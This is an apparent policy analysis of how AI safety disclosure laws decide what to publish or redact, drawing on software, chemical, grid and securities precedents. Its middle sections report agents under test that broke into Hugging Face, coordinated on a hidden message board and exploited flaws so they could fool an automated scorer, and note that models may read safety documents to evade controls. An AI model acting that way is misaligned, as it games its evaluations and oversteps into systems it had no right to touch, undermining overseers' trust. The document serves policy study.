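Swire also explains why secrecy works better for armies than for most software. Soldiers attacking a base get few chances to learn where the mines are, and each attempt is dangerous. A hacker can attack a copy of a program thousands of times and learn from every failure, so a secret defence doesn't stay secret for long. This applies to firewalls, encryption and mass-market software.

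Frontier models fall in between. In a security mailing list exchange quoted in Aitel (2004), *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Swire's critic argued that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that an attacker may not have continuous access to a program on someone else's computer. Most frontier models run this way. An attacker can send a hosted model thousands of requests, but the developer can record them, close the account and change a filter overnight. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can test it in private for as long as they like, so keeping its built-in safeguards secret protects it much less.

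### Five kinds of safety information

What developers publish about safety falls into five groups, which differ a good deal in their use to an attacker.

| Information | Who could use it | What they could learn by testing the product | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Criminals choosing a tool; thieves choosing a target | Most of what a released model will do for them | Warning of what to prepare for |
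| Descriptions of safeguards | People trying to misuse the model | What it refuses, but not always why | Outside experts can look for gaps, and other developers can copy good ideas |
| Known weaknesses | The same people, including less skilled ones if there is enough detail | A good deal, with time, money and some risk of a ban | Developers can check their own models for the same fault |
| Security of model weights | Foreign governments, organised thieves, dishonest staff | Almost nothing | Some assurance, and examples of good practice |
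| Incident accounts | Anyone attacking similar systems | Almost nothing about the developer's internal systems | Causes, warning signs and flaws to fix |

Publishing capability results is mostly harmless because criminals can already test the public model themselves, for example by asking it to write code. The exception is results from tests run with the safeguards switched off, which outsiders can't repeat on the public version. OpenAI runs such tests to measure a model's full hacking ability. Publishing the results would not help attackers use that ability, but it would give them an idea of how much a stolen copy would be worth.

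Charnock and colleagues distinguish between safeguards that shape how a model behaves through training and those that catch particular violations. Publishing the principles a model is trained to follow generally won't reveal a specific weakness, but describing a particular filter or monitoring system might. Developers can also sometimes get the benefits of outside inspection without publication. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several kinds of weakness, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards.

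The danger of publishing a known weakness depends on how much detail the developer gives. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection is 99.79%. An attacker can work out from this that about one attempt in 480 succeeded, but not which ones. A worked example of a successful attack would be far more dangerous, but also more useful to another developer with the same problem. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) raises a further problem that applies to test results generally: some developers may test less rigorously if they must disclose what they find.

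The security of model weights is closest to Swire's military case. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and a general description is enough to show that a company has thought about encryption and limits on staff access. A thief would want more specific details, such as which software the company runs and where its machines are. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe their security standards, encryption and access controls to the government, other participating developers and independent experts. Developers would share known flaws in their training software and the locations of their data centres only with the government.

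Kolt and colleagues concede that their categories overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety measure, but it also makes the model more capable, so it's unclear who should receive the details. Their proposal also concerns recipients who can keep information confidential. Anyone can read a public website, so publishing details there needs a stronger justification.

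### Why AI flaws may be harder to fix

Swire's open-source case depends on defenders being able to use what they learn. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubt that defenders will be as able to do this in AI as they are in software.

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Several critics, drawing on arguments from computer security, said that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that researchers commonly wait before publishing a software flaw.

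Shevlane and Dafoe reply that early publication suits software because software is unusually easy to repair. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks are harder to repair. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key.

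Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that when they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

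This argument mainly concerns weaknesses in society that AI can exploit, and applies less well to flaws inside a model. The developer of a hosted model can close a gap in its filter for every customer at once, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider the easiest kind of fix to spread. But retraining a model takes longer than changing a filter, and a fix for one harmful request may miss others like it. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model. Fixing a frontier model is therefore probably harder than patching a program but easier than replacing a building's locks.

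Shevlane and Dafoe also ask which attackers gain the most. Experts might discover a flaw themselves, and complete beginners might not understand a description of it. The people in between gain most, since they can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. More detail widens this group, as when ready-made code helps people who could not have worked from a written explanation.

They reject the common excuse that a publication does no harm if somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. Legislators who write a disclosure law are choosing such a rule, so they need to consider what an attacker could learn from all developers' documents combined.

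### How a slow fix changes the result

Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that Swire's model ranks its effects only as high or low. Some invented numbers show how the model works when fixes are slow, the case that worries Shevlane and Dafoe.

Suppose a developer publishes a description of a safeguard. There is a 0.3 probability that this tells attackers something new, which would raise their chance of success by one percentage point. There is a 0.4 probability that it prompts a fix, which would lower their chance of success by one point. The expected change is

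0.3 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1 percentage points.

If attackers would otherwise have succeeded in 5% of attempts, they now succeed in 4.9%, so publication has made the model slightly safer.

This assumes that the fix arrives at once. Suppose instead that the information stays useful for 12 months, until the developer replaces the model, and that a fix takes m months. Attackers benefit from what they learned for the whole year, but the fix helps only in the months that remain. On average over the year, the change is

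0.3 − 0.4 × (12 − m)/12.

| Months until the fix | Average change in attackers' chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 points |
| 1 | −0.07 points |
| 3 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.10 points |
| 12 (no fix in time) | +0.30 points |

Publication reduces the risk if the fix takes less than three months and increases it if the fix takes longer. If the fix takes six months, publication increases the risk by as much as it would have reduced it with an immediate fix. Frequent releases shorten the time available. If the developer replaces the model after four months instead of 12, publication reduces the risk only if the fix takes less than one month.

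The result depends just as much on the two probabilities. For a detailed description of how a company protects its weights, 0.6 and 0.1 might be more realistic, and publication would then increase the risk by half a point even with an immediate fix. For a statement that the company hires outside testers, both would be close to zero. The size of the possible harm also matters, since an increase of a tenth of a point is trivial if the worst outcome is a rude answer but not if it is a biological weapon.

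A developer can make a disclosure less useful to attackers by fixing the flaw before describing it. Attackers then learn about a flaw that no longer exists in that developer's model, while other developers whose models share it can still use the warning.

### What OpenAI published after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI did some of this after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets. The attackers were agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work on tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish an account of the attack, because incident reports under the law go only to the state.

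OpenAI (2026) published its first notice of the break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and added an update on 29 July. Its staff presented the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI released a short summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, released a 91-page analysis the same day.

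OpenAI's technical report gives a timeline that is often exact to the minute, names the main piece of software the agents broke through, and explains in words how they combined several weaknesses. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The most useful parts for other developers concern why the agents misbehaved. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The agents had improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Agents that could spend longer reasoning were more likely to join in. Other companies can use these findings immediately by removing impossible tasks from their tests and watching long runs more closely, while the findings would not help an attacker much.

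OpenAI had also begun fixing flaws before it described them in public. On 6 July it reported the first one to JFrog, the company that makes the software, and it later worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. The public report came out seven weeks after that first warning. Companies that run their own copies of the software would still have had to install the patches, so some may have remained exposed when the report came out.

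OpenAI did not publish every detail of the attack on Hugging Face. Its report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents, and the company did not answer a question about this (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The report also contains no code, leaves out the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, and calls one affected company only "Organization 1". Hugging Face's account, from late July, was more technical and included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face could presumably repair most of those systems itself, without waiting for thousands of customers to install an update.

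Leaving out the code probably did little harm to defenders. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would work. A developer can answer nearly all of these questions without explaining how to repeat the attack. Leaving out the prompt is harder to justify, because it is part of the conditions in which the agents misbehaved.

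The outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was also limited, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information from it. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures. The investigators say it made these removals to protect intellectual property, which means it was guarding against rivals rather than attackers. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

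Their access still led to a finding that was missing from OpenAI's report, which describes the agents as cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have stopped them.

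Attackers may also have learned something from the reports. OpenAI expects criminals to adopt groups of cooperating agents, and the reports confirm that about 700 such agents could break into a well-defended company. But anyone who followed the news in July and August would already have known roughly that.

### Public information that the agents used

The agents relied on public information at several points. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials left in a public data set. On 19 July, in a separate episode inside OpenAI's own systems, agents noticed that a machine had a recently publicised flaw in the Linux operating system. They retrieved a published method of exploiting the flaw and adapted it to that machine. OpenAI had not yet fixed the flaw, so this is a real example of the slow fix in the calculation.

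The agents also read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would examine their records and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never turned on such a check. The agents could have submitted the answers they had generated, so the attack on Hugging Face appears to have grown out of an attempt to get past a check that wasn't running. AI models may also read published safety documents, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could use these documents to evade the measures meant to control it.

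SB 53 did not require the disclosure of the credentials, the Linux flaw or the research paper. It is unclear whether any attacker has yet relied on a disclosure that the law does require. Charnock and colleagues discuss this danger as a possibility. The law has been in force for less than a year, and the frameworks published under it are mostly too general to help an attacker much. A case would also be hard to recognise, because a break-in rarely leaves evidence of what the attacker had read. Investigators could trace the ExploitGym paper's influence only because OpenAI had kept records of the agents' reasoning.

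## What happened when other industries published security-sensitive information?

Nobody yet knows whether attackers will use what SB 53 requires developers to publish, but four older disputes over publication give some idea of what to expect. The disputes were about software flaws, accident scenarios for chemical plants, violations of security rules on the American electricity grid, and cyberattacks on listed companies. Researchers have measured both the benefit and the harm of publication only for software flaws. It made companies fix the flaws sooner, but it also led to earlier attacks. American officials restricted information about chemical plants and the grid because attackers might use it, although no publicly known attack had relied on it.

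### Software flaws

The rules for publishing software flaws came from custom and from intermediaries such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of flaws. No general law required people who found a flaw to publish it. In the early 2000s, CERT/CC told the software's maker about a flaw and normally published it 45 days later, whether or not there was a patch. Other people posted flaws immediately on public mailing lists because they thought companies would delay repairs unless customers knew about the danger. Their opponents feared that criminals would read the posts and attack before anyone could respond.

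Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and several co-authors tested both beliefs. To measure the effect on repairs, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran one of the mailing lists. It found that disclosure made a company 137% more likely to release a patch at any given moment, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. For example, if a company has a 2% chance each day of finishing a patch for a secret flaw, the average wait is 50 days. Raising that chance by 137%, to 4.7%, cuts the average wait to 21 days, which saves about as much time as the paper estimated.

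The published version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports almost the same estimate, that disclosure multiplies the chance of a patch by nearly two and a half. The 2006 version also found that companies patched severe flaws faster and flaws CERT/CC had not handled more slowly. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with the companies and gave them useful analysis. Private contact as well as public pressure may therefore speed up repairs.

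These studies were not experiments, and the raw data can show the opposite pattern. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the researchers' data for 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws had waited longer for a patch than privately reported ones. This is probably because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first. The estimated benefit of disclosure therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences.

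*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used records from honeypots, which are computers that researchers set up to attract attackers. On average, flaws with a patch received more attacks than either secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. A patch is itself a disclosure, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to see what the company repaired. After accounting for timing, the study found that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks, whereas a patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then faded.

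A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed publicly with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target systems, and it raised the risk of a first attack on any given day. But the total volume of attacks did not change, according to a course summary from Temple University. Attackers used the flaw earlier and more intensively, then stopped sooner. Full disclosure is therefore worse for customers who are slow to install a patch, but may be better for those who are quick.

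Many customers are slow to install patches. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research that compared the rate at which attackers exploited flaws with the rate at which defenders patched them. Attackers were ahead in about nine of the 15 months studied and defenders in six. Releasing code that exploits a flaw could shift the advantage to either side, depending on the timing.

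Most of the industry has settled on a compromise in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company first and publishes after a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. If a company releases a patch in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the patch. In July 2025 the team also began naming the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing how the flaw worked. Legislators have preferred confidential reports. From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their products.

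These waiting periods date from a time when turning a published flaw into a working attack usually took a skilled person. OpenAI's agents did this themselves with the Linux flaw in July 2026, so users may now have less time to install a patch than the compromise was designed to allow.

### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, most of whom knew little about what the plant contained. Partly in response, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require American plants to plan for serious accidents and tell the public about them. Rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in 1996 required about 15,000 plants to file risk management plans, starting in June 1999.

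The most sensitive part of each plan was the worst-case scenario. For a toxic gas, the plant had to assume that the contents of its largest vessel or pipe escaped in ten minutes, in nearly still air, and that any safety equipment that needed power or an operator failed. It then calculated how far away the gas would still be dangerous, drew a circle of that radius around the plant, and counted the people living inside. The count overstates the likely harm, because wind would carry the gas in one direction. But residents could easily understand whether their home was inside the circle. The EPA later identified 123 plants with more than a million people inside their circles.

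The EPA had planned to put all of this on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a terrorist could use a national database to rank plants by how many people an attack might kill. In late 1998 the EPA agreed to leave the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them. In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which blocked such requests for up to a year while officials weighed the risks of disclosure against its benefits and wrote permanent rules.

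The permanent rules, issued in August 2000, created at least 50 federal reading rooms. A visitor can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, plus those for any plants that could affect the area where the visitor lives or works. Visitors may take notes but not photocopy anything. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for 15,000 plants. A group of 100 people could do it in 15 months, though they would have to identify themselves at each visit.

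Reading rooms therefore make it hard to rank every plant in the country, but they do little to protect a plant an attacker has already chosen. The attacker could learn what the plant stores in one visit to a reading room, and might not need that visit because a large chlorine tank is hard to hide.

There is little direct evidence on either side of the decision. The Justice Department concluded in 2000 that posting the scenarios would increase the risk of terrorism, but it had to base this on what terrorists might want, because the scenarios had never been online. The EPA based its case for openness partly on an older programme that required factories to publish their toxic emissions. Reported emissions fell by nearly half in the programme's first decade, though other rules and changes in reporting probably explain some of the fall.

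There is better evidence that plants could respond from after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within months, Washington's main sewage works replaced its chlorine gas with a much safer liquid. A 2006 survey by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, identified 284 facilities in 47 states that had made their surroundings safer by changing chemicals or processes or by moving. A plant that makes such a change no longer has a frightening scenario to keep secret. The survey doesn't show how many of these facilities acted because the public could read about them.

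The rules have changed repeatedly since then. The EPA took the rest of the plans off its website after the 2001 attacks. In January 2017 it issued a rule that would have let the public request safety information directly from plants, but the next administration repealed that provision in 2019, citing security. In 2024 the EPA restored the right for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, and it put a map of plants on its website. It removed the map in April 2025, a month after announcing that it would reconsider the 2024 rule. The reading rooms still hold the worst-case scenarios.

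### Security violations on the electricity grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the American grid. Under its supervision, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes and enforces the grid's cybersecurity standards. When NERC penalises a company for violating these standards, it files a notice of penalty with FERC.

For about a decade, beginning with the first such notice in July 2010, NERC publicly described the violation and the repair but called the violator an "unidentified registered entity". FERC had given the reason in an earlier order, which warned that naming a company with a vulnerable system could help attackers focus on it. In 2018 FERC received its first Freedom of Information Act request for a violator's name, and many more followed. It checked in each case whether the name, combined with the details already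 public, would help someone plan an attack, and it released a few names.

Those requests led staff at the two bodies to propose nearly the reverse. As FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019) explains, a public cover letter would name the company, the standard it had violated and the penalty. A confidential attachment would contain the details of the violation, the repair and any remaining weakness. NERC would file both documents only after the company had made the repair.

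| Period | Violator's name | Details of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | Withheld, with a few exceptions | Largely public |
| Proposed in August 2019 | Public | Withheld |
| Since September 2020 | Withheld | Withheld |

The staff reasoned that a name and a detailed description are much more dangerous together than either is alone. Keeping names secret was also unreliable, because an employee might leak one or a reader might deduce it from small details in the notice. In early 2019, for example, news organisations reported that an unnamed company facing a $10 million penalty was Duke Energy. The staff conceded that naming companies might attract more phishing and more hackers scanning for weaknesses, but thought an attacker could not work out where to look from a company's name, the standard it violated and the penalty.

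The electricity industry objected. In joint comments quoted by Utility Dive, five industry groups conceded that transparency "may hold some value" but said it could also help malicious actors. S&P Global (2020) reports that consumer advocates, state representatives and members of the public had asked for more information about violations. In September 2020 the staff sided with the industry, saying the comments had demonstrated that disclosure put the grid's security at risk. Rather than just restore the old arrangement, they decided that NERC would ask FERC to treat each entire filing as confidential and would stop posting even redacted versions.

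The staff may have been right to worry about the details, but this doesn't explain why they also gave up on publishing the bare facts. They had argued in their own paper a year earlier that these facts were unlikely to pose a security risk by themselves. An attacker would gain something from knowing that a company had been careless, since the company may still be careless after it repairs one fault. But that benefit should shrink with time, so the staff could have published names after a delay of several years.

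Michael Mabee, a campaigner on grid security, has sued FERC for the names of past violators. Mabee (2025) reports in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* that FERC had given him 141 names and withheld 1,349. All the violations were more than five years old, and most were more than ten. He argues that terrorists would find NERC's public register more useful than the violators' names, because it lists 1,744 companies and what each does on the grid. The register is not quite a substitute, though, because it doesn't show which companies committed violations.

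Mabee's comparison of two notices from July 2010 is more persuasive. Both companies had violated the same standard on staff training and access, and NERC reported that both had fixed the problem. FERC released one company's name in 2019 but refused to release the other's in 2021. Details in the two notices may justify the difference, but an outsider cannot easily tell. Mabee adds that the American nuclear regulator publishes the names of plants that violate its rules. FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) asked the judge to uphold the agency's decision without a trial. Mabee also asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial, and the judge had not decided either request by January 2025.

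FERC still tells the industry what commonly goes wrong, without naming the companies involved. Its staff published a report on security risks in October 2025 that drew on confidential audits, according to the Troutman Energy Report. The next year's report found that some new generators were running before their owners had registered them, and that affiliates and outside suppliers often controlled generation, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Grid companies can use such findings to check their own systems, but customers can't tell from them whether their local company has a problem. Mabee says that in several cases companies asked to recover the cost of a penalty from customers who did not know about the penalty.

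### Cyberattacks on listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, still requires listed companies to report material cyber incidents publicly, but it limits how much technical detail they must reveal. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Since December 2023, companies have had four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is material. The SEC adopted this rule in July 2023 because it thought companies were reporting incidents late, inconsistently or not at all.

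Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, but by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack was discovered. Companies seem to have withheld the more serious attacks, though investors may also have been punishing the concealment.

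Critics of the SEC's proposed rule feared that a company would have to describe its weaknesses while attackers were still inside its systems, so the SEC narrowed the rule. A company must describe the material aspects of an incident's nature, scope and timing, and the incident's actual or likely effect on the business. It may leave out specific or technical information about its systems, vulnerabilities or planned response if disclosing it would hinder the response or repair.

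The Attorney General can also delay a report for up to 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and can extend the delay by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a further 60 days, but only for risks to national security. AT&T received delays in May and June 2024, after hackers copied call and text records for nearly all of its mobile customers, and it told the public on 12 July. The delays gave investigators more time, but customers did not know during those weeks that criminals had their records.

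The cybersecurity incident reports that companies have filed with the SEC so far have given attackers little useful information, and have given investors only slightly more. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed the first year and found that companies disclosed more incidents than before, but that fewer than one in ten disclosures described the material effects. Some companies reported incidents they hadn't judged material, and in May 2024 SEC staff asked them to report these in a different part of the form. A short report filed within days will often be vague because the company doesn't yet know what happened.

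In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV, which locked or stole companies' data and demanded payment, complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the lending software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the attack. The complaint had no legal force because the duty to report did not begin until the following month. But it suggests how a gang could threaten to report a victim to a regulator as well as to publish the stolen data. Leaving technical details out of disclosures would not prevent this, because the gang is exploiting the reporting deadline.

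Banking groups have cited such extortion in asking the SEC to repeal the duty. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) includes letters from a bank and a manufacturers' association, and a joint letter from consumer and privacy groups. The duty was still in force in April 2026, when SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked that any changes also apply to foreign companies listed in the United States. SIFMA represents securities firms, which would benefit from having less to report.

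### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Speed of repair | Detail made public | What readers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Often weeks for a patch, longer for customers to install it | The exact flaw, sometimes with attack code | Install the patch or stop using the program |
| Chemicals | Weeks to change some chemicals, years to rebuild or move a plant | The chemical, the danger zone and the population inside it | Prepare for an accident and press the plant to change |
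| Electricity | Repairs usually made before NERC filed the notice | Until 2020, the violation but usually not the name | Complain to a regulator, if they knew whom to complain about |
| Securities | Often unfinished when the report is due | What happened and its likely effect, with few technical details | Sell shares, or ask whether their own data was stolen |

The software industry's experience is the best guide to the effects of publishing a weakness in a model's filters. The evidence suggests that a publication deadline would make developers fix such weaknesses sooner. Customers of a hosted model have no patch to install, so they would avoid the delay that left many software users exposed. But the comparison is weaker when a new filter only partly fixes the weakness, and weaker still for open-weight models.

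A published test of how much a model could help someone make a weapon resembles a chemical plant's worst-case scenario, since both estimate the harm without explaining how to cause it. But the argument for restricting such information to reading rooms is much weaker for AI. A ranking of 15,000 chemical plants would have saved a terrorist a lot of work, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and anyone who follows the news can guess which models are the most capable. The public can also do less with the information about AI. People near a plant can learn where the danger is and how to shelter from it, but the danger from a model isn't confined to a particular area.

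The grid case is closest to the security of model weights, where a detailed description could help a thief and a repair may take months. But the FERC staff's proposal to separate names from details would not work for AI developers. A safety framework has its author's name on it, and readers could probably identify the company behind an anonymous account of a serious incident because there are so few frontier developers. Officials would have to leave out details or delay publication until the repair is finished.

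The securities rule shows that a company can tell the public about an attack within days without explaining how to repeat it. SB 53 is more secretive, since its incident reports go only to the state. Both rules apply to frontier developers that belong to listed companies, such as Google and Meta. If thieves stole the weights of Google's best model, Google's parent company would have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the theft was material, unless the Attorney General allowed a delay. A privately owned developer might have to report the same kind of theft only to California, and only if the theft led to death or injury or met another part of SB 53's definition of an incident.

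## How do disclosure rules decide what to withhold, and from whom?

The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers decide what to redact but require them to explain their redactions. None of these laws gives outsiders a standing right to compare the published text with the original until Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028. Developers often don't need to redact anything, because they can leave out details when a law requires only a summary.

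### SB 53's redaction clause

The clause covers every document that a frontier developer publishes to meet SB 53's transparency requirements. The California Legislature allows redactions that are "necessary" for one of five purposes:

1. protecting the developer's trade secrets;
2. protecting the developer's cybersecurity;
3. protecting public safety;
4. protecting the national security of the United States;
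5. complying with any federal or state law.

The published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The list does not include embarrassment, fear of a lawsuit, commercial information that falls short of a trade secret, or a confidentiality agreement with an outside testing company. A developer could not lawfully redact a bad test result just because a newspaper would report it. The first two grounds protect only the developer's own secrets and systems, so a developer that wanted to hide a flaw in a supplier's software would have to rely on public safety or on another law.

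In practice, the developer judges which redactions are necessary, and its explanation can be short. "Details of our monitoring system, removed to protect cybersecurity" would probably be enough. A reader could not tell from this whether the missing passage described the software or reported that staff ignore half its alerts.

Keeping the full text for five years helps only if someone asks for it, and SB 53 does not require the developer to show it to anyone. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, as he has demanded other material from OpenAI. A large frontier developer that removed a passage without a valid ground would violate the publication requirement and could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

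The developer's own staff are another check on redactions. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act and tell the attorney general. One of these employees who has read the full framework could therefore report an improper redaction.

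The larger gap is that the clause covers redactions but not omissions. A developer that leaves an awkward finding out of a risk summary has not redacted anything, so it probably doesn't have to explain. The main limit on this is the ban on materially misleading statements. Redactions also attract attention, so a cautious lawyer will usually prefer to omit material rather than redact it.

### One test result in four versions

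Suppose a developer tests a filter meant to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. Its testers make 2,000 attempts to get past the filter, and 40 succeed. Splitting a request across several conversations works in 30 of 100 attempts, while all other techniques combined work in 10 of 1,900. The developer expects to need six weeks to fix the weakness.

It could report this invented result in four ways:

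- The full version gives all the figures, the technique and the date of the repair.
- The redacted version reads: "Of 2,000 attempts, 40 succeeded. Most used [method removed to protect public safety]. We expect to fix this in six weeks."
- The summarised version reads: "Our filter blocks the great majority of attempts to obtain help with cyberattacks, and we continue to improve it."
- With regulator-only reporting, the state receives the full version in confidence and the public reads nothing about the test.

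| Version | What a customer learns | What a rival learns | What an attacker learns | What a regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The filter fails about once in 50 attempts and has a gap for six weeks | A fault that its own filter may share | Which technique to use and for how long | Everything |
| Redacted | The failure rate, and that a gap exists | That one technique causes most failures | That such a technique exists, and how long there is to find it | The same as the public, unless it can demand the original |
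| Summarised | That the developer ran a test and seems satisfied | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | The same as the public, unless it can demand the original |
| Regulator only | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

The full version would greatly help an attacker. Suppose the developer closes an account after five attempts, and the attempts succeed or fail independently. An attacker who uses the testers' mix of techniques has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98⁵), while one who knows the best technique has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵).

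The redacted version omits the technique, but attackers can still learn from it that there is something to find and that they have six weeks. A better redaction would also remove the date but keep the failure rate, which customers need most.

The summary protects against attackers about as well as silence does, but it gives customers too little information to compare this filter, which stops 98% of attempts, with one that stops 99.5%. A regulator that sees only the summary can't make the comparison either. Regulator-only reporting suits a dangerous gap that the developer has not yet closed, but it depends on the regulator to act, since customers don't know to take precautions.

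The best arrangement would probably combine these versions. The developer would publish the failure rate at once and tell the regulator about the technique in confidence. It would publish the rest after closing the gap and warning other developers whose filters might share it. None of the three state laws requires this.

### Who can read the original

New York nearly gave state officials access to developers' full safety protocols. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the version of the law that the governor signed in December 2025 would have required large developers to make unredacted protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to hire an independent auditor every year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version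 moved oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services to align with California's law.

The final text from the New York State Senate copies California's redaction clause almost word for word. It provides no right of access to the unredacted documents and requires no audit. The new office can partly make up for this, because it may consider regulations that require developers to send it their frameworks, but the text does not specify whether developers would have to include the redacted passages.

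In Illinois, the auditor reads the unredacted documents and checks compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction clause. The auditor should therefore be able to judge whether the developer needed each redaction and described it properly. This is the most direct check on redactions in any of the three states.

Illinois officials will see less than the auditor does. The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly provides only for a redacted copy of the audit report to go to them, even on request. Latham & Watkins reads it the same way, but according to a summary in the National Law Review, developers send officials the full reports. The Act does exempt any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some.

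The audit has weaknesses of its own. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although it cannot make the payment depend on the result. The developer also redacts the auditor's report before publishing it. If the auditor objected to a redaction, the developer could redact part of the objection too, though only on one of the usual grounds.

Under the European Code of Practice, the regulator receives the full documents and the public receives at most summaries. Signatories may also remove sensitive commercial information, a wider category than trade secrets, from these summaries.

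| Rule | What the public can read | What the government receives | Outside reader of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework and risk summaries, with redactions | No right to the redacted passages | None by right |
| New York, 2025 version | Safety protocol, with redactions | Access to the unredacted protocol | Yearly auditor |
| New York, final version | Framework and risk summaries, with redactions | No automatic right, though the office may require frameworks | None by right |
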